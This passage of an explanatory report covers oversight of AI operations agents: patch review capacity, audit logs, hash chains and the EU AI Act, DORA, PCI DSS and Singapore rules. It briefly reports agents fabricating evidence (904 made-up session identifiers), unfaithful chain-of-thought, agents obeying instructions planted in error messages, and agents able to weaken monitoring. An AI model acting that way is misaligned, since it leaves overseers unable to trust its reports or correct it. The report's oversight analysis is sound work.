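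At Tencent, approval could help because the operator knew about plans the agent couldn't find. In the invoicing example, neither the tool nor the approver knows about the dependency, so approval adds a delay and a responsible person but no protection. A test on a copy of the system that includes the invoicing program would probably expose the problem. But Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit flaws once they're known.

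### Ten times as many patches

Reviewers can quickly run out of time. If a company has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on patches, and a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can review 60 patches a day.

| Patches a day | Review hours needed | Minutes available per patch | Backlog after five days at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 120 | 60 | 15 | 300 |
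| 400 | 200 | 4.5 | 1,700 |

At 40 patches a day, the reviewers have time to spare. If the volume rises tenfold and they keep doing proper reviews, 1,700 patches are waiting after five days. Clearing those would take another 28 working days even if no new patches arrived, and attackers could use the unpatched flaws in the meantime. If the reviewers instead clear every patch the day it arrives, they have four and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a recommendation but not to discover that the invoicing program depends on PHP.

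The company would need 34 reviewers to keep up. Bank of America used contractors to increase its patching workforce by a third. If the number of patches had grown tenfold and everyone did the same work as before, each patch would have received about 13% of the earlier time. The bank's actual increase in patches isn't public, and its contractors may write and install fixes as well as review them.

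Reviewers who are short of time or tired also catch less. In Anthropic's Claude Code trial, paid testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Patches are different from commands, but those rates can serve as an illustration. Suppose 1% of patches are faulty:

- At 40 patches a day and a 17% catch rate, about 0.33 faulty patches get through each day, or one every three days.
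- At 400 patches a day and a 5% catch rate, about 3.8 get through each day.
- At 400 patches a day and a 17% catch rate, about 3.3 get through each day.

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of patches, so reducing reviewer fatigue would prevent relatively little of it. If automated tests caught 80% of the faulty patches first, only 0.8 a day would reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers caught only 5% of those, fewer than one a day would get through.

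A company could measure how often its reviewers catch bad patches by secretly adding harmless copies of known ones to the queue and blocking their deployment. If reviewers caught 14 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 21%. That would be precise enough to show whether the company can rely on its reviewers.

### Automate the rollout or slow it down

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the November outages. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed while "testing and deployment safeguards remain stuck at human speed". On this view, people slow down testing and rollout, and companies should automate more of both.

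Technology vendors have an interest in this conclusion, and their claims about speed should be treated with caution. Shah says AI can find a vulnerability in seconds but gives no measurements, and adds that it may fail to identify what else the fix will break. Even if an agent could write and install a patch in seconds, some faults, such as a slow memory leak, would take longer to appear.

Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can itself increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organizations are cutting out tests and cross-checks to go faster and save money.

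Steinhauer considers some outages acceptable for the sake of security. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying flaws.

Which course is better depends on the patch. Another day of testing is worthwhile if

**reduction in outage risk × cost of an outage > risk of an attack that day × cost of an attack**

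Suppose an extra day of testing a security patch cuts the chance that it causes an outage from 1% to 0.2%, and an outage would cost $1 million. The extra day of testing is worth $8,000 on average. Suppose also that a successful attack would cost $20 million. If attackers are already using the flaw, the risk of a successful attack might be 0.1% a day. Waiting a day would cost $20,000 on average, so the company should install the patch now. If nobody outside knows about the flaw and the risk is only 0.01% a day, waiting would cost $2,000 and the company should test first.

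By this reasoning, an internal network such as NSANet might justify more testing than a public website, because it would be harder for outsiders to reach. But the NSA has unusually capable adversaries, and a successful attack could harm it far more than an outage.

Companies could also reserve human review for the patches that need it. If 360 of the 400 daily patches affected only systems that a staged rollout could quickly restore, the five reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of the other 40. But to sort the patches correctly, the company would have to know which systems each one touches, and Shah says approvers can't see that.

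*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on loading docks in Amazon's warehouses, where a fault can spread within minutes. Before a new version of the agent takes over, it runs in *shadow*, which means it receives the same live alarms as the current version but its answers have no effect. People review the cases where the two versions disagree, as well as corrected versions of the agent's tools before those go into use. This lets them approve the software instead of each decision it makes.

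Reviewing only the alarms on which two versions of an agent disagree can save people a lot of reading. On 1,500 past alarms, one version was right 97.2% of the time and an improved version 98.2%. If each alarm has one correct answer, the two can disagree only when at least one is wrong, which is at most 4.6% of the time. People would have had to review no more than 69 of the 1,500 alarms, but they would not have seen any on which both versions gave the same wrong answer.

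The web shop could test its PHP update in a similar way, by sending copies of real orders to a patched copy of its systems and comparing the results with the live ones. The patched copy would have to include the invoicing program, and it must not charge customers twice. The approver would then see that the patched copy had stopped producing invoices, and could refuse the update without knowing in advance that the two programs were connected.

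## What audit logs can show about an agent's change

When nobody approves a change beforehand, later reviewers depend on the audit log. A good log shows what the agent did, what information it had and how to reverse the change. It can also mislead a reviewer who treats the agent's own explanation as a record of what happened.

### Two changes to a web shop

Suppose an alarm goes off at 02:07 on a Saturday because 4% of the web shop's checkouts are failing. An agent restarts the checkout program, which helps for three hours. When the failures return, the agent doubles the program's memory limit. The log might hold these two entries:

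| Field | Restart | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert at 02:07, 4% of checkouts failing | Same alert again at 05:10 |
| Agent identity | `checkout-repair-agent` | Same |
| Model and prompt | Model version of October 2, prompt version 18 | Same |
| Data read | Last 10 minutes of errors and memory use | Same measurements, 05:00 to 05:10 |
| Tool call | 02:11, `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout` | 05:14, `kubectl set resources deployment/checkout --limits=memory=512Mi` |
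| Permission used | Role that may change the checkout program | Same |
| Approval | None; rule 3 allows one restart a day | None; rule 7 allows limits up to 512 |
| Resulting state | 0.1% failing at 02:16 | 0.1% failing at 05:19 |
| Rollback reference | None; a restart has no earlier version | Version 42, with the limit at 256 |

Each field answers a different question:

| Field | Question | What a reviewer loses without it |
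|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why did the agent act? | The difference between a repair and an unprompted change |
| Agent identity | Which agent did it? | A way to separate its changes from an engineer's |
| Model and prompt | Which version of the agent decided? | A way to find other changes by the same faulty version |
| Data read | What did the agent know? | The difference between bad judgement and missing evidence |
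| Tool call | What exactly changed? | The target and size of the change |
| Permission used | Why did the system accept the command? | The permission that someone may need to remove |
| Approval | Who agreed, or which rule made that unnecessary? | The difference between no approval and a lost record of one |
| Resulting state | Did it work? | Any evidence beyond the agent's own report |
| Rollback reference | What should we go back to? | Time, because someone has to work out the old setting |

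A reviewer could find three problems in these entries. The agent checked only ten minutes of memory use, which is too short a period to reveal a slow leak, so it had no good reason to rule one out. Kubernetes restarts the program when its limit changes, so the recovery at 05:19 doesn't show that the higher limit helped. The agent changed the live system but not the settings file in version control, so the next deployment may bring back the old limit.

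The arguments of a tool call can matter more than its name. In an example from Microsoft, an agent restored a website's connection to its database by running two commands an engineer had approved. One created a firewall rule named "AllowAzureServices". Microsoft warns that the addresses in that rule let in traffic from any Azure service, not just the website. A log that kept the rule's name but not its addresses would make the change look harmless.

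Azure SRE Agent logs much of its activity by default. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine kinds of event, including model calls, tool calls with their arguments and results, and approvals. A shared identifier links the events that belong to one request. Each incident's entry also records the agent's mode and whether it resolved the incident or only helped. The fields Microsoft lists don't include a prompt version or a rollback reference, so customers may have to record those themselves.

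Records of approvals need detail too. Tencent's approval cards record who approved which action and when, according to Ao and colleagues. A reviewer would also want a copy of what the card showed, because it would be unfair to hold an approver responsible for a danger the card left out.

### Whose name is on the change

An agent that works entirely under an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, leaves log entries that look like the engineer's own. Nobody can then count the agent's mistakes separately, or revoke its access without also revoking the engineer's.

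Azure SRE Agent uses its own identity first and asks to borrow an administrator's credentials only if it lacks a permission. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the administrator then sees a button labeled "Grant permissions" instead of the usual "Approve action". In a longer investigation, the agent can reuse the borrowed credentials for every operation in that task, so one click may put the administrator's name on several operations.

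The agent also relies on people's accounts to connect to some other services. It reaches GitHub through the account of whoever set up the connection, and it sends emails and Teams messages on a person's behalf (Microsoft lists the identity behind each kind of operation). GitHub would presumably show the person who set up the connection as the author of the agent's pull requests, so a reviewer would need the agent's own log to see that the agent made them.

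Microsoft is now testing a type of identity for agents in Entra, its service for managing accounts. Entra's log has a field called `agentType` that shows whether an agent started or carried out an action. Ordinary service identities have the value `notAgentic`, and so, probably, does any SRE Agent still using only its original identity. Agents can also have user accounts, whose activity appears among the events for human users. Microsoft notes that a program retrieving the log must specifically request the value that marks these accounts, so a search that leaves it out could miss them.

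An agent's changes are harder to trace when it works across several systems. AWS's log records Azure SRE Agent under a session name that identifies the agent but not the investigation (Microsoft, November 2026 announcements). If the agent handled two incidents at once, a reviewer would have to separate them by time or by the resources involved. In another example, one team's agent sends another team's agent a request to examine a network gateway, and an engineer then approves a rollback in a group chat (Microsoft). Each agent has its own log, so a reviewer would need at least two logs and the chat to reconstruct what happened.

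An agent's identity also doesn't determine who is responsible for it. Microsoft requires a human sponsor for every agent in Entra and offers automated workflows to keep the sponsor's name up to date. A reviewer can contact the sponsor, but the sponsor may know nothing about a particular change.

### Writing the entry before the change

If an agent logs a change only after making it, a crash in between leaves a change with no entry. Databases avoid this with *write-ahead logging*, and Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, apply the same method to agents. Every entry has an identifier, a time, a source, a destination and a status. For the shop's memory limit, it would work like this:

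1. The system writes "set the limit to 512" and marks the entry incomplete.
2. The agent runs the command.
3. The system marks the entry complete.

If the agent crashes before step 3, the entry stays incomplete. A reviewer can then see where to look but not whether the command took effect, so someone still has to check the live system.

Li and colleagues also use the log to replay incomplete operations. This is safe for "set the limit to 512", which has the same result however often it runs. But if the limit starts at 256, running "add 256 to the limit" twice would raise it to 768 instead of 512. In the Azure network system that Malik describes, each tool is therefore marked as safe or unsafe to repeat.

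SAFEFLOW also links each log entry to the user's task, and a monitor checks that the agent's actions still serve that task. If a step fails, the system issues a warning for the later steps that depend on it. A reviewer could use the same links to find what else a bad change affected.

### Hash chains and missing entries

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. *Append-only storage*, which accepts new entries but rejects changes to old ones, protects the log only if neither the agent nor anyone else whose actions the log covers can switch the protection off. Malik's system keeps an "immutable" record of every tool call and its side effects, but Malik doesn't explain what prevents alterations.

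According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across a customer's whole subscription, even at its read-only permission level. It could therefore weaken the monitoring that people rely on to notice its mistakes.

A *hash chain* makes alterations detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short number, and a changed text almost always gives a different number. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

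**hash of this entry = H(previous hash, this entry)**

In a toy version, a number stands for each entry. Each hash is the remainder when 5 times the previous hash, plus the entry, is divided by 97. The first entry has no previous hash, so its calculation starts from 0.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2: 40 | 5 × 21 + 40 = 145, remainder 48 | 5 × 21 + 41 = 146, remainder 49 |
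| 3: 33 | 5 × 48 + 33 = 273, remainder 79 | 5 × 49 + 33 = 278, remainder 84 |

Anyone who saved the final hash, 79, can see that something earlier has changed. Real systems use much stronger hash functions, such as SHA-256, which make it impractical to find a different text with the same hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the company has to keep copies of the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach. If it makes a copy every hour, that person could still change or delete up to an hour of recent entries without detection.

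The chain also protects only what entered the log. It does not reveal whether an entry was false when written or whether an action went unlogged. Microsoft's guide to preparing Windows web servers for its agent describes several ways that records can be missing (Microsoft). An optional log records a setting's old and new values and the account that changed it, but only for changes made with the usual management tools. To catch direct edits to the configuration files, administrators also need to set up file auditing. On a busy server, an application log of the default size can overwrite a day of events within an hour.

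Some agents leave almost no record. Developers can open a read-only version of Azure SRE Agent in Azure's portal, and it runs under the developer's identity. The only record after a session is a transcript the developer can download. This version can't change anything itself, but a developer may act on its bad advice, and a reviewer without the transcript couldn't tell where the idea came from.

Companies can find some missing entries by comparing independent logs. If Kubernetes' records show a new memory limit at 05:14 and the agent's log has no entry at that time, either a person or another program made the change or the agent's log is incomplete.

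### The agent's explanation of itself

The shop's agent might add a note to its second change: "Traffic has outgrown the memory limit. There is no sign of a leak." The harness, the software around the model, records the tool call when it happens, but the model writes the note, which may be wrong about the fault and about the agent's reasons. Here the agent had looked at ten minutes of memory use, which is very weak evidence that there is no leak.

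Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store that too. Anthropic researchers tested how complete such reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1.

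In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked whether one thing was greater than another, then separately asked the reverse question. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers like these on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

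Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The second test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a hidden influence that pushed both answers in a consistent direction. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved repairing servers, so the percentages don't apply to current agents.

The log should also list the data an agent read. Software can then flag any evidence the agent cites but never received, such as the 904 session identifiers that Disney's agent made up.

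The same list can reveal influences missing from the agent's explanation. If an attacker plants an instruction in an error message, the agent may follow it and describe the change as an ordinary repair. A reviewer who has the error message can still find the instruction.

### A common format for agents' records

Companies often use agents and monitoring tools from different suppliers, so they need compatible records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit for tracing work is a *span*, which records one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and running an agent.

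A span can include the agent's version, the model the agent requested and the model that answered. In one of the project's examples, the request names `gpt-4` and the answer comes from `gpt-4-0613`. Recording both names helps if a supplier updates a model without changing its general name.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, including calls in which the model requests a tool. Running the tool is a separate operation with its own span. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a command the model requested ran, which matters when a permission check or a person may have blocked it.

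OpenTelemetry's fields for running an agent don't cover approval, the permission used or how to roll back. Companies can add their own fields, but those may not match another supplier's. The conventions were also still in development in May, with no public date for a stable version, according to Greptime (2026), a company that makes a database for monitoring data. One update had renamed the field for the model's provider, so an alert that searched for the old name could stop working without anyone noticing. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry says existing tools should keep their old format unless the user opts in to the new one.

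Agents may soon write much of the code that produces audit logs. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which agents add logging to other AI software. A program called Weaver checks the records against the semantic conventions, and engineers review the plan and the pull request. Weaver can catch a badly formatted record, but an engineer may still have to notice when an operation produces no record.

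### Too much to read, and too sensitive to keep

A complete log is far too long to read. In one of Microsoft's sample entries, the input to a single model call is 29,828 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 22,000 words of English, which would take about an hour and a half to read. Reviewers can save time by starting with the actions that changed something. On the Amazon team where 96.9% of tool calls only read data, they would have 31 of every 1,000 calls to examine first.

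Full logs can also contain passwords and customers' personal data, because agents read them while investigating. OpenTelemetry warns about this and leaves out the text of messages by default. But without that text, a reviewer may not know what the agent saw. A company could keep the text in a separate store that few people can open, and put only a hash of the text in the main log. It could then delete personal data without breaking the hash chain, though the law may require it to keep some records for a minimum period.

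Even a full log doesn't let a reviewer replay a decision exactly. A model can give different answers to the same input. OpenTelemetry has a field for the *seed*, a number that controls some of this randomness, but describes it only as making the same result "more likely". The live system will also have changed since the decision.

A reviewer can run the agent many times on the saved input, in a copy of the system where its commands do no harm. If the agent raises the memory limit without checking for a leak in 6 of 20 runs, it probably makes that mistake between about 12% and 54% of the time in that situation. This estimate is often more useful than an exact replay, because the company needs to know whether the mistake is likely to happen again.

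### When an alert turns a record into supervision

Most logs help only after the harm is done, and even an early record, such as Knight Capital's 97 emails, does not prevent harm if nobody acts on it. An alert on a log entry counts as supervision if it reaches someone who can still stop or reverse the change.

The delay before a log entry arrives reduces the time people have to stop a change, and its length depends on how the company collects its logs. According to Microsoft, Azure's monitoring software collects a Windows web server's request logs about every five minutes. That is fast enough for a rollout that pauses for hours, but too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

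The web shop has more time. If the program does leak memory, it filled 256 mebibytes in about three hours, so at the same rate it will take at least six to fill 512. If any second repair for the same fault triggered an alert, an engineer would be paged at 05:14 and have until after 11 a.m. to look at a longer memory graph, find the leak and roll back last week's release. Without the alert, the log would contain the same information, but on a Saturday it might go unread until customers' checkouts started failing again.

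## What laws and standards require

Suppose a bank in the EU handles card payments and is listed in New York. At 2 a.m., its AI agent is alerted to a serious flaw in the operating system of the bank's 40 payment servers. The agent tests the supplier's patch on a copy, installs it on one server, checks for errors, and patches the other 39. The engineers are asleep, and nobody approves the change.

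Several sets of rules could apply to this patch, and they differ in force:

| Rules | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding law | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DORA and its technical standard | Binding law for EU financial firms | Apply now |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Binding law for companies listed in the US | Applies now |
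| PCI DSS | Contractual standard for firms that handle card data | Applies through contracts |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Version 1.5 |

### Why the AI Act probably doesn't cover this agent

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". This probably doesn't cover an agent that keeps payment servers secure, since the agent is unlikely to count as a safety component and the servers are unlikely to count as critical digital infrastructure.

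The EU narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance do not qualify.

The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as physical harm and physical damage, which leaves little room to argue that a bad patch qualifies because it endangers customers' money. They also exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that only installs security patches is probably excluded.

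The second part concerns who uses the agent. The Commission's list of critical digital infrastructure includes cloud computing, data centers, DNS services and public communications networks, but not banks. Even a company in one of these categories counts only if an EU country has formally identified it as a critical entity. The bank's cloud provider might qualify, but most of its repair agents would still not be safety components. If an AI agent had caused the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, it would have made services unavailable without directly causing physical damage.

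In the Commission's examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimize a network or predict its load are not.

An agent that controls physical equipment is more likely to be covered. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exempts a system that warns electricity operators of coming outages, partly because a person decides whether to switch loads. If an agent switched the loads, that reason would no longer apply, though the Commission's other reason, that the warning is only one precaution among several, might.

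A company can't fully rely on these examples. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts were also published in May, before the Omnibus changed the definition. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

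### When the high-risk duties start

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, a date also listed in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the general date is now August 2, 2028. Those laws also cover machinery, but the Omnibus moved it to its own set of rules. No operations agent therefore has to meet the high-risk duties in December 2026.

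Some agents may not have to meet these duties even in 2027. A supplier that puts a type of system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Agent suppliers often replace the underlying language model, and it is unclear whether this would count as a significant change.

### Logging, oversight and the stop button

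Three articles of the Act matter most for an operations agent that does count as high-risk.

**Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For most systems, the article states the purposes of the log but doesn't list the fields it must contain. A company could probably comply without recording everything a reviewer needs, such as the version to roll back to.

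Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, deployers must also give the people who oversee the system the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, an on-call engineer who can see the agent's alerts but isn't permitted to stop it would lack the necessary authority.

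The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

That last condition is hard to meet if someone stops the bank's agent after it has patched 20 of the 40 servers, because two versions of the operating system are then running side by side. If the payment program behaves differently on the two versions, stopping there could be worse than finishing. The supplier would have to design the stop so that the agent either finishes the patch on all 40 servers or rolls back the 20 it has patched.

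Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval of each action only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The EU's lawmakers could have written a similar rule for every high-risk system, so its absence suggests they didn't want to require prior approval for all of them.

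But the article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. A stop button would not have helped with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, and nobody could have reversed the deletion without another copy. To make oversight of such actions effective, a supplier may have to build in approval or a delay. This is an interpretation that no court can test against a real case until the duties start.

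### DORA already requires approval

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) matters much more for the bank. This EU law on the technology of banks and other financial firms has applied since January 2025. It covers every change to a firm's systems, whether a person or an agent makes it.

Article 9 of DORA requires firms to ensure that all changes are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled way. Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) lists the same six steps for the firms that DORA allows to follow simplified rules. The night patch does well on most of them:

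| Step | What the agent provides | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A log of the patch, servers and times | Protection against changes to the log |
| Tested | Results from a copy of the servers | Other programs that depend on them |
| Assessed | An estimate of the blast radius | A check of that estimate |
| Approved | Nothing | Any approval at all |
| Implemented | One server first, then the rest | A long enough wait between servers |
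| Verified | Error rates after each installation | Faults that take hours to appear |

The technical standard that fills in DORA's details is also binding, and its Article 17 requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence" of the functions that approve changes from those that request and implement them. The bank's agent both requested and implemented the patch, and no separate function approved it. If the patch was treated as a routine change, it would almost certainly break this rule.

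For emergency changes, explicitly including patches, the standard instead requires firms to have procedures to document, reassess and approve the changes after making them. If attackers were already using the flaw, the bank could let the agent install the patch at 2 a.m. and have a person assess it in the morning. The bank would already need an emergency procedure with adequate safeguards, including a way to abort the change or recover from a failure.

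A bank can't treat every patch as an emergency, because a separate rule for emergencies would be pointless if ordinary changes could also be approved after they were made. If its agent installed 300 patches a month and classed 290 as emergencies, the bank would have trouble defending that to a supervisor.

The standard also says that test systems may normally hold production data only if it has been anonymized, pseudonymized or randomized. A firm can make an exception for a specific test, for a limited time and with approval. The bank therefore couldn't let its agent freely copy last night's payments to a patched test system, even though real traffic might expose faults that artificial data would not.

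The standard requires firms to log changes, protect the logs against tampering and deletion, and detect when logging fails. Firms must also synchronize their systems' clocks, which makes it easier to compare an agent's log with other records. Unlike the AI Act, the standard lets firms decide how long to keep their logs.

A financial firm would still be responsible for the patch if it bought the agent from a supplier. The standard repeats DORA's principle that financial firms remain fully responsible when they use outside technology providers.

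### Card payments and financial reporting

PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard. It isn't a law, but card networks and the banks that process payments require it by contract. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, requires firms to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of release, a deadline that favors automation.

The standard treats code review and change control separately. Firms must review software written by or for them before release, using people, automated tools or both. If a person does the review, that person must know how to review code securely and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result. The night patch comes from an operating system supplier, so the review rule doesn't apply to it. The rule would apply if the agent wrote its own fix for the payment program.

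PCI DSS's change control requirements cover both kinds of fix. Each production change needs a documented reason, a description of its security impact, tests, a way to return to a secure state, and approval by "authorized parties". The bank's agent could write most of that documentation. Unlike DORA's technical standard, PCI DSS does not explicitly allow emergency patches to be approved afterwards, so the bank would probably need an authorized approver available at 2 a.m. or advance approval.

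Firms can also meet many PCI DSS requirements in their own way, under the standard's *customized approach*, if they analyze the risk and show an outside assessor that their method achieves the requirement's objective. A firm that wanted software to approve changes could try this, but it would need evidence of how often the software misses bad changes.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is binding US law, but it doesn't mention patches or code review. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and auditors of larger companies must give their own opinion. The payment servers are relevant to this assessment if they feed figures into the bank's accounts.

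The detailed requirements come from audit practice. An auditor typically samples changes and looks for a request, test results, and approval by someone who didn't develop the change. The auditor also checks whether developers can put their own changes into production. An agent that writes, approves and deploys a fix with one set of credentials would fail this kind of audit test.

Sampling may miss occasional failures. If 1% of an agent's changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change only about 22% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵). With complete logs, an auditor could compare every change with the list of approvals and find all the unapproved ones.

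### Singapore's advice on irreversible actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* dates the first version to January 2026. The framework, which IMDA updated in June, is voluntary.

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. The approval request should be short and make the risk clear.

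The night patch may be easy to reverse, but a failure could stop the bank's payments, so it would probably count as high-stakes. One company in the framework is stricter still. Dayos, which automates business software, scores each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
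|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

The bank's patch would fall into the last group, so the Dayos agent wouldn't touch it.

IMDA also suggests that systems refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is sensible for deletions, which can usually wait, but refusing an urgent patch leaves the flaw open until an engineer is available. DORA's emergency procedure suits urgent patches better, provided that the agent can roll them back.

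The framework warns that approvals can become a formality. It suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast responses may mean nobody is reading the requests.

### Can a second agent approve the change?

The bank could add a second agent that reviews the first agent's patches and blocks those it considers unsafe. This may satisfy separation of duties, depending partly on the wording of each rule. DORA's technical standard requires independent "functions" and PCI DSS requires "authorized parties" for changes, and neither phrase clearly rules out software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", so a second agent couldn't be the only overseer of a high-risk system.

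The practical case for having a second agent approve changes is fairly strong. It can review them at any hour without fatigue. It may also catch more problems than a person would, as Claude Code's automated check did in Anthropic's comparison with paid testers, so a bank that insisted on a human approver could end up with the weaker check.

The objection is that two agents may not be independent. They may make the same mistakes if they use the same model, and they may rely on the same incomplete map of which systems depend on the payment servers. Using a different model would help with only the first problem.

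Separation of duties also protects against dishonest employees. An engineer who can edit both agents' instructions can write a malicious change and make the second agent approve it. Two agents then give less protection than two people, because with a human reviewer the dishonest engineer would have to persuade a colleague. The bank would need at least different teams to control the two agents, separate credentials for each agent, and a pipeline that rejects any change the second agent hasn't approved.

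IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents among the measures that should complement human oversight, and it holds the organization and its human overseers accountable for what the agents do. This suggests that IMDA wouldn't accept a second agent as a full replacement for a person. Dayos says checks by several agents are one development that might eventually lead it to automate some production changes, so it doesn't consider them sufficient yet.

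AS 2201, a standard from the US audit regulator, lets an auditor rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company still manages changes to its programs well. One example of such a control is a script that blocks any patch with a failed test. A language model used as a control can give different answers to the same request, and its supplier may update it, so an auditor would probably have to test it repeatedly, much as they test controls that people carry out.

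Under DORA's current wording, a bank could argue that a second agent is an independent function. Relying on that argument alone would be legally risky, especially for payment servers.

### Can a person approve a policy in advance?

The bank could instead have a person approve a policy once and let the agent act whenever a change fits it. IT departments have long done something similar with *standard changes*, routine, low-risk changes approved in advance. If one team writes the policy and the agent only carries it out, the approval still comes from someone independent of the agent.

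The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires management to approve a firm's process for making changes, and separately requires the firm to approve the changes. The second requirement would be redundant if approving the process were enough. This makes it harder for a bank to argue that approving a broad policy also approves the changes made under it. The bank could reply that approving a well-defined group of changes is more specific than approving a process.

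How convincing that reply is depends on the policy. Compare these two:

- "Install the supplier's security patches on the payment servers, one server at a time, if all tests pass. Roll back if more than 0.5% of payments fail."
- "Keep the payment servers secure."

Someone who approves the first policy knows roughly what will happen, although they can't know whether a future patch will break another program. Approving the second policy leaves the choice of change to the agent, which might delete and rebuild a server to secure it.

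Standing approvals can also cover more than the approver intended, as Kiro's trusted commands did. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, lets users permanently approve a type of command within a project. If a later command looks similar but seems riskier, for instance because it also writes a file, CodeBuddy can request approval again.

An approval that covers a shorter period would give the person more control. In IMDA's framework, the data privacy company Terminal 3 describes an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorization specifying which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them.

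The bank could do the same with patches. At 6 p.m., having seen the test results for each patch, someone outside the operations team would sign an authorization listing the patches, the servers and the number of servers the agent may change at once. The authorization would expire at 6 a.m., and the deployment system would reject anything not on the list. A patch for a flaw announced at 1 a.m. would not be listed, so the bank would still need its emergency procedure and someone to review the patch in the morning.
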